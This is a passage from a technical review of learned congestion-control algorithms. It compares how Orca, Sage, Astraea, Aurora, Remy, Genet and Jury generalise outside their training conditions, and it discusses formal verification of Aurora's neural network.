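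Part of the disagreement may come from the measure. For two flows, an index of 0.95 corresponds to a goodput ratio of about 0.63, which looks much less impressive. Even a ratio of 0.5, Orca's best result at one BDP, gives an index of 0.90. Liao and colleagues chose a different measure for Astraea's reward because the index changes little when flows are nearly equal.

Mazilu and colleagues found another possible explanation in Astraea's published code, which enables fair queueing at the emulated bottleneck. With fair queueing, the link keeps a separate queue for each flow and serves the queues in turn. An aggressive sender fills only its own queue, so all flows with enough data to send get similar shares, whichever controllers they use. A test on such a link shows little about whether the controller itself is fair. In the Sussex tests, which used a single shared queue, Astraea was very fair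 within its training range, but less so than its designers had reported.

It is unclear whether the published experiments used fair queueing. At least one probably did not, because fair queueing would have stopped Aurora from starving the other flows in Liao and colleagues' test, but the runs with Astraea may have been configured differently. This affects how to interpret one of the most encouraging results for Astraea, a test in which up to 1,000 flows, 200 times the largest number in training, shared a link almost equally. The result is strong evidence that the policy generalises to many more flows if fair queueing was off, but if it was on, the near-equal sharing may have come from the queueing rather than the policy.

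### Failures inside the training range

Sage failed to compete with CUBIC even on links with buffer sizes that its training covered. At a base RTT of 100 ms, with a buffer of one or four BDP, a Sage flow eventually lost all its capacity to a single CUBIC flow. This happened whichever flow started first, and sometimes after Sage had taken most of the link. Yen and colleagues had tested how Sage shares a link with CUBIC under only one combination of settings. Mazilu and colleagues reproduced their result, but it did not hold across a wider set of tests.

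The usual measure of compatibility doesn't penalise this failure. Researchers call a controller friendly to CUBIC if it takes no more bandwidth than CUBIC does, even if it gets almost none.

Sage was also slow to share with another Sage flow. At a base RTT of 80 ms and a buffer of one BDP, the two flows reached equal shares 110 seconds into the experiment, about 70 seconds after the second flow joined. The final measurements looked good because the test ran long enough for the flows to converge, but many real transfers would have ended before then.

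Astraea also lost to CUBIC. With a buffer of four BDP, CUBIC took almost the whole link at base RTTs above 60 ms. The link was within Astraea's training range for much of this test, but the competitor was new, since every flow in training had used Astraea's own policy. Adding CUBIC to the training might not have helped much, because the reward penalises delay. When CUBIC fills the buffer, Astraea reduces its window in response to the delay, and CUBIC takes the freed capacity. Vivace has no training range, yet it also lost to CUBIC at all three buffer sizes. The preference for low delay is probably a large part of the cause for both controllers.

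### When capacity and base RTT keep changing

The responsiveness test used a single flow, so fairness did not affect the results. Every 10 seconds, Mazilu and colleagues drew a new capacity from 1 to 100 Mbps and a new base RTT from 20 to 200 ms, both uniformly at random. They kept the buffer at 638 KB to match the average BDP. They ran the 300-second experiment 50 times, for a total of 1,500 link settings. They tested every controller on the same sequences.

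CUBIC performed best, with BBRv3 slightly behind, probably because BBRv3 can wait up to three seconds before probing for extra capacity. Astraea achieved less than half the optimum, and Sage had the lowest average. In one run, Orca's sending rate collapsed when the base RTT rose sharply, and it did not respond when capacity increased ten seconds later. CUBIC's results on the same sequences show that much of the lost throughput was avoidable.

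Vivace did much worse than CUBIC and BBRv3, although its designers had reported that it beat every rival in a similar experiment with base RTTs of only 10 to 100 ms. Vivace's monitor interval grows with the RTT, so it adapts more slowly on longer paths, and a cap on how quickly it can raise its sending rate slows it further.

The test included both network settings and changes between settings that the controllers had not been trained on. Only about 40% of the settings had both a capacity and a base RTT within Astraea's training range. Sage's training data included changes in capacity, but only by a few fixed multiples. None of Sage, Astraea or Orca had been trained on runs in which the base RTT changed.

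### An outdated minimum RTT

A simple example shows why such a change is difficult. Take a 100 Mbps link with a base RTT of 20 ms and a sender with a 250 KB window, which fills the link without a queue. The route then changes and the base RTT becomes 100 ms. The queue is still empty, but the sender's minimum RTT is still 20 ms. A controller that treats anything above the minimum as queueing calculates

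100 ms − 20 ms = 80 ms

of queueing delay, none of which is real. If it holds the window at 250 KB, its throughput is

2,000,000 bits ÷ 0.1 s = 20 Mbps

The other 80 Mbps go unused. The buffer is empty, so the link drops no packets and nothing signals a fault. Filling the link would take a window of 1,250 KB.

The controller cannot recognise the mistake from these measurements alone. Suppose that the base RTT had stayed at 20 ms and the capacity had fallen to 20 Mbps. With the same 250 KB window, 200 KB would sit in the queue, and once the link settled, the sender would measure exactly the same throughput and RTT:

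| | Capacity falls to 20 Mbps | Base RTT rises to 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput with a 250 KB window | 20 Mbps | 20 Mbps |
| RTT with a 250 KB window | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Loss, with a 250 KB buffer | None | None |
| Window that fills the link without a queue | 50 KB | 1,250 KB |
| Result of halving the window to 125 KB | 20 Mbps, 50 ms | 10 Mbps, 100 ms |

A queue and a longer path need opposite responses, and the sender has to change its window to tell them apart. If a smaller window lowers the RTT but not throughput, there was a queue. If it lowers throughput but not the RTT, the path is longer. A policy that receives several past intervals could in principle learn this distinction, but only if its training includes both cases.

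Mazilu and colleagues identify this dependence on the minimum RTT as a main cause of the poor results of Orca, Sage and Astraea. The problem arises when the base RTT rises, since after a fall the sender soon measures a lower RTT and updates its minimum. If a controller keeps the lowest value from the flow's entire history, as Astraea does, its estimate of the base RTT is therefore likely to become less accurate as the run continues. After ten random draws from 20 to 200 ms, the lowest base RTT would average about 36 ms, while the average base RTT is 110 ms.

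Hand-designed controllers don't adapt to the longer path instantly either. In the example, BBR's window would limit it to 40 Mbps until the old minimum RTT expired, after ten seconds at most. CUBIC doesn't use the minimum RTT to set its window. If the window had just grown back to 500 KB when the route changed, CUBIC would also start at 40 Mbps. Without losses, the window would keep growing along its usual curve and reach 1,250 KB after about 11 seconds.

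The minimum can also be wrong from the start of a flow. Suppose Orca joins a 100 ms path on which CUBIC has already filled a buffer of four BDP. The full buffer adds 400 ms, so Orca's lowest measurement may be close to 500 ms, and the highest throughput it observes is small. In the Sussex tests, Orca got almost no capacity in this situation. With a buffer of one BDP, Orca dominated CUBIC when it started first, but shared the link fairly when CUBIC did. The results thus depended on what Orca had been able to measure at the start.

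Jumps in base RTT do occur on real paths. In *Unveiling TCP BBR Dominance in Starlink Internet*, De Silva, Pokhrel and Kua (2026) measured traffic over the Starlink satellite network and found that the RTT shifted in steps about every 15 seconds, as the user's dish switched between satellites. That is frequent enough to cause trouble even for BBR, because Cardwell and colleagues chose the ten-second limit on the assumption that routes usually change less often. De Silva and colleagues suggest that a sender able to predict or detect a switch could measure the base RTT again immediately.

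The jumps of up to 180 ms in the Sussex test are probably much bigger than most jumps on Starlink. Starlink's satellites orbit at about 550 km, so switching from one directly overhead to one 25 degrees above the horizon adds less than 10 ms to the round trip, even if the path to the ground station lengthens by the same amount. A different route between satellites could add more. The test's results therefore show what happens under severe changes and should not be taken as typical of satellite links.

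### Random loss changes the ranking

In a second version of the responsiveness test, Mazilu and colleagues kept the base RTT at 100 ms and added random packet loss. Every 10 seconds they drew a new loss rate from 0 to 5% and a new capacity from 1 to 100 Mbps. CUBIC and BBRv3, the two best performers in the first version, performed much worse in this one.

CUBIC treats every packet loss as a sign of congestion, so a 1% loss rate on a 100 ms path limits its throughput to about 1.4 Mbps. Most of the loss rates in this test were higher.

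BBRv3 can cope with a little loss, but three in five of the loss rates drawn would be above its limit of 2%. Between its probes for more capacity, it lowers its rate in each round trip by roughly the share of packets lost. At 3% loss, 25 round trips would reduce the rate to

0.97²⁵ ≈ 0.47

or less than half its starting value. A probe would normally restore the rate, but BBRv3 ends a probe when loss exceeds 2%.

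Orca, Sage and Astraea tolerated the random loss and did slightly better than in the first version. Vivace did better than all three, partly because sending faster at 100 Mbps keeps raising its score as long as loss stays below about 5%. Its designers had tested loss rates only up to 1%, and Vivace did worse here than in their experiment, perhaps because some of the loss rates here were so close to 5%.

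The three trained controllers recovered only a little of their lost throughput in the second version, where the base RTT stayed constant, so the outdated minimum RTT may not be their only problem. The added loss may have offset some of the benefit, or the controllers may also respond poorly to rapid changes in capacity. A test that changed only the capacity would help separate these explanations, but the first version also changed the base RTT and the second added loss.

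Several of these difficulties can occur together on real links. In De Silva and colleagues' measurements over Starlink, a BBRv3 flow running alone on the connection reached median download speeds of 134 to 248 Mbps, depending on the city at the other end. BBRv3 was much faster than CUBIC in most of the six cities, although CUBIC had done slightly better in the emulated test without random loss.

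## Experiments that change what a controller learns from

The controllers in the Sussex tests differ in design, inputs, reward and training links, so it is often unclear which difference made one fail. Experiments that keep the design fixed and change only the training can show the cause more directly.

### Remy and its training ranges

Six years before Aurora, Winstein and Balakrishnan, in *TCP ex Machina* (2013), presented Remy, a program that designs congestion controllers automatically. The user describes a range of networks and a pattern of traffic, and Remy searches for the controller with the highest average score on simulated networks from that range. The score for each flow is usually

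log(throughput) − δ × log(delay)

where δ sets how much delay matters. The resulting policy is a table of rules instead of a neural network.

With each acknowledgement, the sender updates three numbers: the average time between acknowledgements, the average time between the send times of the acknowledged packets, and the latest RTT divided by the minimum RTT. It then looks up the rule that covers those values. The rule gives a factor to multiply the window by, an amount to add to it, and a minimum time between packets.

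Remy begins with one rule that covers every possible input. It simulates at least 16 networks, finds the rule that the senders use most, and tries about 100 variations of that rule's action on the same networks. It keeps the best variation and repeats the search until no variation improves the results, then moves on to the next rule. After every four passes through the table, it splits the most-used rule into eight by dividing each input's range at the median. Winstein and Balakrishnan's general-purpose tables ended up with 162 to 204 rules.

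With this procedure, Remy makes many finely tuned rules for inputs that are common in training. An input that never came up in training falls under an existing rule, whose action Remy set for other conditions. For example, packets of 1,500 bytes arrive at least 0.8 ms apart on a 15 Mbps link but can arrive 0.08 ms apart on a 150 Mbps link. Training only at 15 Mbps does not lead Remy to make a separate rule for gaps of 0.08 ms.

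Winstein and Balakrishnan tested the effect with two tables, both for paths with an RTT of 150 ms and up to two senders. They trained one at exactly 15 Mbps and the other at 4.7 to 47 Mbps. They compared both with CUBIC, helped by a router that kept flows in separate queues and dropped packets early to limit delay. The table trained at 15 Mbps did best at that speed, but its score fell quickly at lower and higher speeds. The wider table beat the router-assisted CUBIC over almost all of its range and then deteriorated too.

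Controllers sometimes performed well outside their training range. The general-purpose tables were trained at 10 to 20 Mbps with RTTs of 100 to 200 ms. Winstein and Balakrishnan tested them on recordings of two American cellular networks, where capacity varied from 0 to 50 Mbps and the RTT was 50 ms. With four senders, the best table still offered better combinations of throughput and delay than any hand-designed controller in the test. With eight senders, the advantage was narrow. The result surprised them, and they wrote that they knew of no way other than exhaustive testing to predict how a table would handle unexpected inputs.

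### Which ranges are costly to widen

If narrow training is risky, the obvious remedy is to train on everything. Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues, in *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control* (2014), used Remy to measure what that costs. They trained separate controllers for narrow and wide ranges of one property at a time and tested them all over a wide range:

| Property | Narrowest training | Widest training | Cost of the widest training | Narrowest controller outside its range |
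|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link speed | 22–44 Mbps | 1–1,000 Mbps | 3% less throughput and 46% more queueing delay at 22–44 Mbps | Worse score |
| Number of senders | 1–2 | 1–100 | Lower throughput with few senders | Long queues or repeated packet loss with 100 senders |
| Base RTT | 150 ms | 50–250 ms | Little | Good at 50–250 ms, very poor below 50 ms |

Training for a wider range of link speeds reduced performance only slightly. The controller trained for the thousandfold range matched or beat CUBIC at every speed from 1 to 1,000 Mbps, with or without the router's help.

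The trade-off was much larger for the number of senders, because the right behaviour at one end of the range is harmful at the other. A sender that shares a link with one other flow should take up spare capacity quickly, but if a hundred senders do this, they overload the link. In the test with a limited buffer, they sent more repeat packets than new ones. A controller trained for up to 100 senders avoided this but was too cautious when there were only a few.

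A sender can also observe its link's speed more easily than the number of its competitors. Faster links deliver acknowledgements closer together, and when Sivaraman and colleagues removed each of their controller's four inputs in turn and retrained it, performance fell most without the short-term average of these gaps. None of the four inputs measures the number of senders. This suggests that training on a wide range of conditions reduces performance only slightly when the inputs show which condition the sender is in, and more when similar inputs require different actions.

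More surprisingly, a controller trained at RTTs of 145 to 155 ms worked from 1 to 300 ms, about as well as the one trained at 50 to 250 ms, while one trained at exactly 150 ms did very badly on short paths. Perhaps a controller trained at a single RTT can learn rules that depend on that exact value, and even slight variation stops those rules from working well. If so, varying a property slightly in training may matter more than covering its whole range.

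Training on a simpler network layout than the real one also did limited harm. On a path with two bottlenecks, a controller trained for one bottleneck had 17% less throughput than one trained for both, but still had 7.2 times the throughput of CUBIC. Astraea's good result on three bottlenecks in the Sussex tests is consistent with this.

These results all come from simulation, although Sivaraman and colleagues trained the controllers in one simulator and tested them in another, so the controllers could not succeed just by exploiting quirks of the first. Remy also needed up to a year of processor time, or about five days on an 80-core machine, before most controllers stopped improving. The results therefore show what a wide training range allows after a thorough search, and ordinary training may not match them.

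### Remy's test with other kinds of policy

Remy's tables might generalise poorly just because they are tables. *Generalization in Learned Congestion Control* (Nguyen, Grant and Abraham, 2026), a Stanford University course project, compared them with two alternatives in Remy's simulator. One was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The other was code that a language model, GPT-5.3-codex, rewrote over 15 rounds, starting each time from an earlier version and its scores.

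Each policy chose the same three actions as Remy's rules. Nguyen and colleagues tested them at 99 link speeds from 1 to 1,000 Mbps, with two senders, an RTT of 150 ms and unlimited buffers. They used the score

S = log₂(throughput / capacity) − log₂(delay / minimum RTT)

A score of 0 is perfect, and halving the throughput or doubling the delay costs one point.

At 15 Mbps, Remy's table for that speed did best, just ahead of the neural network trained at the same speed. The network seemed to hold up slightly better at nearby speeds. The evolved code did worse at 15 Mbps but far better on fast links. One version scored between −0.22 and −0.48 on links from 39 to 1,000 Mbps, while Remy's table fell to −1.88. Without a queue, a score of −0.48 means using 72% of the link, and −1.88 means using 27%. On slow links the evolved code was erratic. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that how well a policy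 generalises depends on the direction in which conditions change.

The evolved code had an advantage in training because the language model received separate scores for six speeds across Remy's wider range of 4.7 to 47 Mbps. When the model received only a score for 15 Mbps, it never improved on the programs it started from. Remy's table for the wider range is therefore the fairer comparison. Even so, most of the speeds at which the code did well were far above any used in its training.

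The code itself suggests why. Nguyen and colleagues ran the process eight times from four different starting programs, and all eight final programs estimated the BDP by dividing the minimum RTT by the average time between acknowledgements. On a 150 Mbps link with an RTT of 150 ms, that gives

150 ms ÷ 0.08 ms = 1,875 packets

which is correct, whether or not training included 150 Mbps. A table has no such formula, and returns the same action for every input that a rule covers. But the language model may simply have reproduced designs it already knew, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, so the result may owe as much to human engineering as to learning. The formula also depends on the minimum RTT, which goes out of date when a route gets longer. A test with a constant RTT could not expose that weakness.

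The study by Nguyen and colleagues is small. They had limited computing time for Remy's tables and trained only one table and one neural network for each condition, and the experiment with more than 100 Aurora policies showed how much the random seed alone can matter. One of their comparisons is also inconsistent. They write that no evolved program beat Remy's 15 Mbps table on average across link speeds, but they report −0.44 for the best program and −0.63 for the table, which would mean the program did better.

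### Genet's diagnosis

The learnability study found that one controller can cover a very wide range of link speeds, but Xia and colleagues found in 2022 that ordinary reinforcement learning often fails to produce such a controller. They used Aurora's code to train policies on three ranges of network conditions. The widest had maximum capacities of 0.1 to 100 Mbps, base RTTs of 10 to 400 ms, queues of 2 to 200 packets, random loss of up to 5%, and capacity that could change during a run. The middle range was a third as wide as this, and the narrowest was a ninth as wide.

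Each policy was then tested on new links from the range it was trained on. Policies trained on wider ranges had a smaller advantage over BBR. Even policies that beat BBR on average did worse than BBR on a substantial share of the links within their training range.

Xia and colleagues attribute this to each training step using only 20 to 50 randomly chosen links. When the range is wide, one batch may consist mostly of fast links with short queues and the next of slow, lossy ones, so the two batches change the policy in different directions. Remy, by contrast, compares every candidate action on the same set of networks.

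The reward may add to the problem, because Genet's reward for congestion control, like Aurora's, rises in proportion to throughput. Doubling throughput from 50 to 100 Mbps therefore counts 50 times as much as doubling it from 1 to 2 Mbps. With Remy's logarithmic score the two count equally, so fast links cannot dominate the training in this way. Xia and colleagues also varied several properties at once, while Sivaraman and colleagues varied one, so the two studies are less contradictory than they look.

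Training on recordings of real networks did not solve the problem. Xia and colleagues trained one policy on recorded cellular links and another on recorded Ethernet links, both from Pantheon, a public platform for testing congestion control. Each policy did worse than BBR on recordings of the other type of link. A set of recordings also covers a limited range of conditions, which may be narrow.

### How Genet chooses training links

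Genet is Xia and colleagues' remedy. It is a form of curriculum learning, which means changing the mix of training examples as training proceeds instead of drawing them from a fixed range. Genet looks for links on which a hand-designed rule does much better than the current policy and adds more of them to the training. The steps are:

1. Train the policy for ten iterations on the current mix of links.
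2. Search for the settings p (maximum capacity, RTT, queue size and so on) that give the largest value of

   Gap(p) = R(rule, p) − R(learned, p)

   where R is the average reward over ten random links with those settings.
3. Change the mix so that 30% of training links come from the new settings and 70% from the old mix.
4. Repeat until the mix has changed nine times.

Calculating the gap for one combination of settings takes 20 simulated runs, ten with the rule and ten with the policy, so trying every combination is impractical. Genet instead uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a rough model of the gap from the settings tried so far to choose which to try next. In Xia and colleagues' tests, this method found a gap in 15 tries that was almost as large as the one random search found in 100. Genet starts each search from scratch because the policy's weaknesses change as it learns.

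The gap to the rule is similar to the stand-in for regret that Hè and colleagues used to judge finished controllers, but Xia and colleagues use it to guide training. They also considered the gap to the best possible result, which earlier work on adversarial traces had used. That gap is large on a link whose capacity jumps unpredictably, because no real controller could foresee the jumps, and more training on the link achieves little. When a simple rule outperforms the policy on a link, a better result is clearly possible. Xia and colleagues trained a policy further on each of 73 random settings, and the gap to the rule predicted the improvement better than the gap to the best possible result did.

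The method can miss a policy's weaknesses in conditions where the rule itself does badly. CUBIC loses most of its throughput under random loss, so a policy that also does poorly there shows little or no gap. When Xia and colleagues used CUBIC as the guide, the search rarely found weaknesses related to random loss. They suggest using several rules and taking the largest gap to any of them.

Genet also risks making the policy forget what it learned first. After nine changes, the original mix makes up

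0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04

or about 4% of the training links, although Xia and colleagues put it at about 10%. The last three settings alone account for about 66%. They report only mild forgetting, and found that reserving a minimum share for the original mix made the results worse. A broad mix in the early rounds may be enough to teach the basics, but the small final share means that Genet's policies owe a lot to a handful of settings.

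### What Genet's tests found

On 200 new links from the widest range, Genet's congestion controller earned 14–24% more reward than the three policies trained in the ordinary way. The reward combines throughput, latency and loss, so this does not mean 14–24% more throughput. There was no clear ranking among the three ordinary policies. Training was easier on the narrow range but covered little of the test, while the wide range included all the test conditions but produced a poorly trained policy. Giving ordinary training twice as many iterations as Genet didn't close the gap.

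The improvement carried over to recordings of real networks. Xia and colleagues trained policies only on artificial links and tested them on 121 cellular and 112 Ethernet recordings. Genet's policies earned higher rewards than policies trained in the ordinary way on the same links. Each version of Genet used either CUBIC or BBR as its guide in training, and its policies beat that guide on a much larger share of the recordings than the ordinary policies did.

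They also compared Genet with BBR and CUBIC on live Internet paths, running each controller at least five times. The results for congestion control were:

| Path | Controller | Throughput | 90th-percentile latency | Loss | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BBR | 164.2 Mbps | 57 ms | 9.1% | −36 |
| 1 | CUBIC | 158.2 Mbps | 57 ms | 0.7% | 104 |
| 1 | Genet | 180.5 Mbps | 56 ms | 0.6% | 152 |
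| 2 | BBR | 0.21 Mbps | 3.3 s | 4.1% | −1,721 |
| 2 | CUBIC | 0.21 Mbps | 7.0 s | 22.1% | −4,273 |
| 2 | Genet | 0.20 Mbps | 6.4 s | 2.7% | −3,178 |
| 3 | BBR | 5.4 Mbps | 1.6 s | 1.4% | −706 |
| 3 | CUBIC | 6.6 Mbps | 1.4 s | 3.8% | −719 |
| 3 | Genet | 4.9 Mbps | 1.2 s | 0.8% | −440 |

On path 1, Genet performed best at a speed well above the 100 Mbps maximum used in its training. On path 2, it performed worse than BBR, with about twice the latency and slightly less throughput.

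Xia and colleagues report that Genet failed at congestion control on one live path, and they blame a queue deeper than any in training. They identify the path as path 3, but their measurements show Genet beating both hand-designed rules, CUBIC and BBR, on path 3 and losing on path 2. Multiplying latency by throughput gives an estimate of how much data was queued. This is about 125 packets for CUBIC on path 2, which is within the training limit of 200, and about 710 for BBR on path 3. These estimates are crude, because the latency includes travel time and other traffic may have shared the queue. Still, if the measurements are labelled correctly, Genet coped with the deep queue and lost on a path whose queue may have been ordinary. Path 2 was also extremely slow, close to the bottom of the training range. The live tests therefore confirm that Genet can lose to a hand-designed rule, but the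 deep queue may not be the reason.

Xia and colleagues do not claim that Genet guarantees good performance outside the training range or protects against conditions chosen to cause harm. Genet measures the gap only for settings its user has listed. If the list stops at 100 Mbps, the search never tries a 1 Gbps link, so training never rewards good behaviour there.

For congestion control, the list covers capacity, RTT, loss, queue size and how often capacity changes, but not the number of competing flows or changes in base RTT during a run. A longer search over these parameters would therefore not have found failures like Orca's after a jump in RTT, or Sage's against CUBIC.

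### Jury's change of inputs

Another approach is to change the policy's inputs so that their values on an unfamiliar link resemble those from training. Tian, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Fairness Generalizability for Learning-based Congestion Control with Jury*, began with Astraea, which shared a 100 Mbps link fairly but not a 350 Mbps one. They suspected that the unfairness came from Astraea's throughput inputs, which take values on fast links that never occurred in training.

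When Tian and colleagues retrained Astraea without those inputs, it could hardly learn to share links fairly, even the ones it trained on. Flows in the same queue experience nearly the same delay and loss, so a controller with only those inputs will make the same change to a large flow as to a small one. To even out their shares, it also needs some indication of each flow's size.

Jury's neural network receives only the changes in RTT and in the share of packets delivered from one interval to the next. The model outputs a range of possible adjustments, given by a midpoint μ and a radius δ. A fixed formula then determines the adjustment within that range according to how much of the link the flow occupies.

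The sender estimates that share from how its throughput responds to its own rate changes. If it multiplies its sending rate by a, and its throughput is multiplied by g as a result, then on a full link

share = (a − g) / (g × (a − 1))

Suppose two flows fill a 100 Mbps link, one with 80 Mbps and the other with 20 Mbps. If the large flow raises its rate by 10% while the other stays the same, its throughput rises only 1.9%, to 88/108 of the link, or 81.5 Mbps, and the formula gives a share of 0.8. If the small flow raises its rate by 10% instead, its throughput rises 7.8%, to 22/102 of the link, or 21.6 Mbps, and the formula gives a share of 0.2. The formula doesn't require the link's capacity as an input.

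The final adjustment is

μ + (1 − 2 × share) × δ

With μ = 0 and δ = 0.5, the large flow's adjustment is −0.3 and the small flow's is +0.3. Jury applies each adjustment to the flow's congestion window with Aurora's formula, so the large window shrinks by about 0.7% and the small one grows by about the same percentage. This repeats every 30 ms until the shares are equal. If the link has spare capacity, throughput rises as fast as the sending rate, so the estimated share is 0 and the flow takes the highest adjustment in the range.

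The formula requires precise measurements. Jury changes its window by at most 2.5% at a time. On a 20 Mbps link, a flow with a fifth of the capacity receives about ten packets in 30 ms, and 2.5% of that is a quarter of a packet, so one interval gives almost no information about the flow's share. Jury averages its measurements over time and limits extreme values. When the chosen adjustment is close to zero, Jury usually makes the largest possible increase or decrease instead, because it cannot measure a response unless the rate changes. Tian and colleagues report that noise did not severely affect the results, since errors in many small steps tend to cancel out.

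### How far Jury's results reach

Tian and colleagues trained Jury and retrained Astraea, Orca and Aurora on the same narrow range of links. The links had capacities of 20 to 100 Mbps, base RTTs of 10 to 60 ms, buffers of 0.8 to 1.5 BDP and random loss of up to 0.1%. No controller therefore had the advantage of a wider training range in the comparison.

In 60 tests with three flows on links of up to 400 Mbps, Jury averaged 0.94 on Jain's fairness index, the highest of the eight controllers. Orca averaged 0.91, only slightly lower. With one flow, Jury used most of the link's capacity at up to 600 Mbps, while Aurora and Orca left capacity unused above 300 Mbps. When the base delay went beyond the training range, Orca used less than 20% of the link's capacity.

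Tian and colleagues also tested Jury much further outside its training range. On a simulated satellite link with an RTT of 800 ms and 0.74% random loss, Jury used more than 75% of the capacity and added less than 5% to the base delay. On a 10 Gbps link, a hundred times the highest capacity in training, it used about as much of the link as BBR, with less delay. These are some of the strongest results for any learned controller outside its training range, but they come from Jury's designers, and the Sussex group did not test Jury.

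Inputs that ignore absolute speed cannot be the whole explanation, because Aurora's inputs ignore it too. Jay and colleagues' original Aurora kept links almost full at more than twenty times the highest capacity it was trained on, but the retrained version began to fall short at about three times the highest capacity in its training. Both versions had the same design, so the difference must have come from the training links, the reward or the details of retraining.

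Jury's inputs may also help with route changes, a problem Tian and colleagues did not set out to solve. Jury's neural network receives changes in RTT but never the minimum RTT. After a change to a longer route, this input jumps once and then returns to zero, so an outdated minimum cannot mislead the neural network. However, a full queue of constant length also produces no change in RTT, so the neural network has to infer the queue from earlier changes in RTT or from the effect of its next rate change. Tian and colleagues kept each path's base RTT constant in their tests with long delays, so whether Jury recovers well from a route change remains open.

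Learn-to-Probe (2026) instead looks for signals that tell conditions apart. Removing a signal makes unfamiliar links look like familiar ones, but it can also make two links look alike when they need different treatment. For example, a longer path and a growing queue both raise the RTT, and a sender has to vary its window to tell them apart. Jury's forced rate changes are a simple form of such probing, although their purpose is to measure the flow's share.

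### What each approach can fix

Choosing better training links works when the policy could do well with its existing inputs but has trained too little on the links that would help it improve. This seems to explain much of the weakness that Xia and colleagues found within the wide range, since the policy improved without any change to its inputs. The approach also adds no work for the sender, because it changes only the training.

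Training on more conditions cannot resolve an ambiguity in the inputs. If a long path and a long queue look identical to the policy, adding more long paths to the training will make it send more aggressively in both cases, and adding more long queues will make it send more cautiously in both. Extra training can also reduce one weakness and create another. When Sivaraman and colleagues trained a controller for up to 100 senders, it lost throughput with only a few. Fine-tuning a finished policy on its failures can similarly worsen its normal performance.

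Changing the inputs can remove an ambiguity or stop a change in link speed from mattering, but it does not teach a policy how to handle a kind of competing flow it has never encountered. Jury's formula guarantees equal sharing only if the other flows also run Jury. When Tian and colleagues included CUBIC flows in training, Jury competed with CUBIC better than the other learned controllers did but still took the smaller share. They say this behaviour may not carry over to other networks.

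How well a controller competes for bandwidth depends heavily on the senders it trained against. Sivaraman and colleagues trained one controller only against copies of itself, and another against a conventional loss-based sender half the time. On a 10 Mbps link shared with a conventional sender, the first got less than its fair share. The second got its fair share, with 36% more throughput and 37% less queueing delay than the first. But when no conventional sender was present, the second caused more than twice the queueing delay of the first for the same throughput.

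Neither approach can fix failures caused by the controller's structure. Xia and colleagues point out that Aurora has to collect perhaps 10 to 50 acknowledgements before each decision. At 12 Mbps, 50 acknowledgements take 50 ms to arrive. If the capacity suddenly drops to 1.2 Mbps, they take 500 ms, so Aurora reacts most slowly when the queue is growing fastest. CUBIC and BBR can react to every acknowledgement. Genet may find a large gap on such links and add more of them to training, but the policy still cannot act sooner.

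A controller that learns during the connection is not limited to a fixed training range, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that good generalisation may require such learning. *Mutant* (2025) describes a controller that learns online from whichever existing controllers are performing best, and reports that it beat them in most conditions. In *PolicyCache* (2026), Tian, Wang and colleagues also propose learning within a single flow. These controllers must learn quickly because each trial takes at least one round trip and uses the live connection. Vivace, which also searches for better rates as it runs, adapted too slowly on long paths in the Sussex tests.

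## Adversarial tests and formal verification

A controller that does well on a thousand test links may fail on the next one, however wide its training range. Formal verification tries to prove that a controller behaves acceptably for every input in a given set, while adversarial testing searches for the conditions that harm it most. The two methods' results on learned controllers seem to conflict. A verifier could certify hardly any of Orca's decisions as stable under small measurement errors, but when a trained adversary attacked Orca and several hand-designed controllers, Orca lost less of its performance than the others did.

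### What formal verification asks

A verification query has three parts: a network N, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its output. The question is whether

for every input x: if P(x) holds, then Q(N(x)) holds

For Aurora, P might be that the last ten intervals all had delay close to the minimum and no loss, and Q might be that the output is not negative, so the sender does not slow down. The verifier either finds an input that satisfies P but breaks Q, which is a concrete example of bad behaviour, or proves that no such input exists.

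Ordinary testing cannot cover every combination of inputs to Aurora. The network has 30 inputs, and trying only ten values of each would take 10³⁰ tests. A verifier can instead make use of the network's simple structure. In the Aurora network that researchers checked, each hidden neuron outputs either its weighted sum or zero. For any given pattern of which neurons output zero, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs. The 48 hidden neurons allow about 280 trillion patterns, but a solver can rule out most of them in large groups.

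### What the checks of Aurora found

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) introduced a verifier called whiRL and applied it to Aurora and to two other learned systems, for video streaming and job scheduling. The verifier found that Aurora could slow down immediately after ten intervals of excellent conditions. But whiRL could follow only a small number of consecutive decisions, so it was better at finding violations than at proving that none existed.

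*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) extended the tool to endless runs. To prove that Aurora eventually slows down if heavy loss persists, the verifier looks for k decisions in a row without a reduction, starting from any possible history. If no such sequence exists, no endless one can exist either. Each extra decision adds another copy of the network to the query, so the work grows quickly. Proving that Aurora eventually speeds up in excellent conditions needed k = 2 and took a few seconds, while proving that it eventually slows down in poor ones needed k = 5 and took about four and a half hours.

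whiRL's second proof was wrong. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, rechecked it with their own tool and found a counterexample in which Aurora can keep holding or raising its rate on a link with a very small buffer, where at least half of all packets are lost. The whiRL researchers confirmed the mistake, which came from writing the property down incorrectly. By Yang, Zheng and Chen's account, the first result is also weaker than it sounds, because although both tools proved that Aurora would not hold its rate constant forever in excellent conditions, both also found runs in which it never raised the rate.

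Yang, Zheng and Chen then measured how much loss it takes to make Aurora slow down reliably. With delay near the minimum, Aurora was certain to lower its rate only if the sender had sent at least 50 packets for every one acknowledged, a loss of about 98%. Between 50% and 99% loss, its neural network's output could reach about 86 for some histories. By Aurora's rate formula, that would more than triple the sending rate in one interval.

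These inputs are extreme compared with Aurora's training runs, which began at no more than 1.5 times the link's capacity with at most 5% random loss, or about 1.6 packets sent for each one acknowledged. The verifier can also combine values in ways that no real link would produce, such as a history that jumps between 50% and 99% loss at constant delay. A counterexample therefore shows what the neural network would do with an input, but someone still has to judge whether a link could cause that input. A proof, by contrast, covers realistic and unrealistic inputs alike, provided the property is written correctly.

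### Using disagreement to choose a policy

Amir, Schapira and Katz also trained several copies of Aurora to about the same reward and found that they failed under different conditions. Some failed to slow down, but only when the highest recent loss reading was at least twice the lowest. For others, the absolute level of loss mattered.

Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, turned the differences into a method of selection. They reasoned that there are many ways to be wrong but few ways to be right, so policies that handle an unfamiliar input well should give similar outputs. For two policies N₁ and N₂ and a set of inputs Ψ, they defined the disagreement as the smallest α for which

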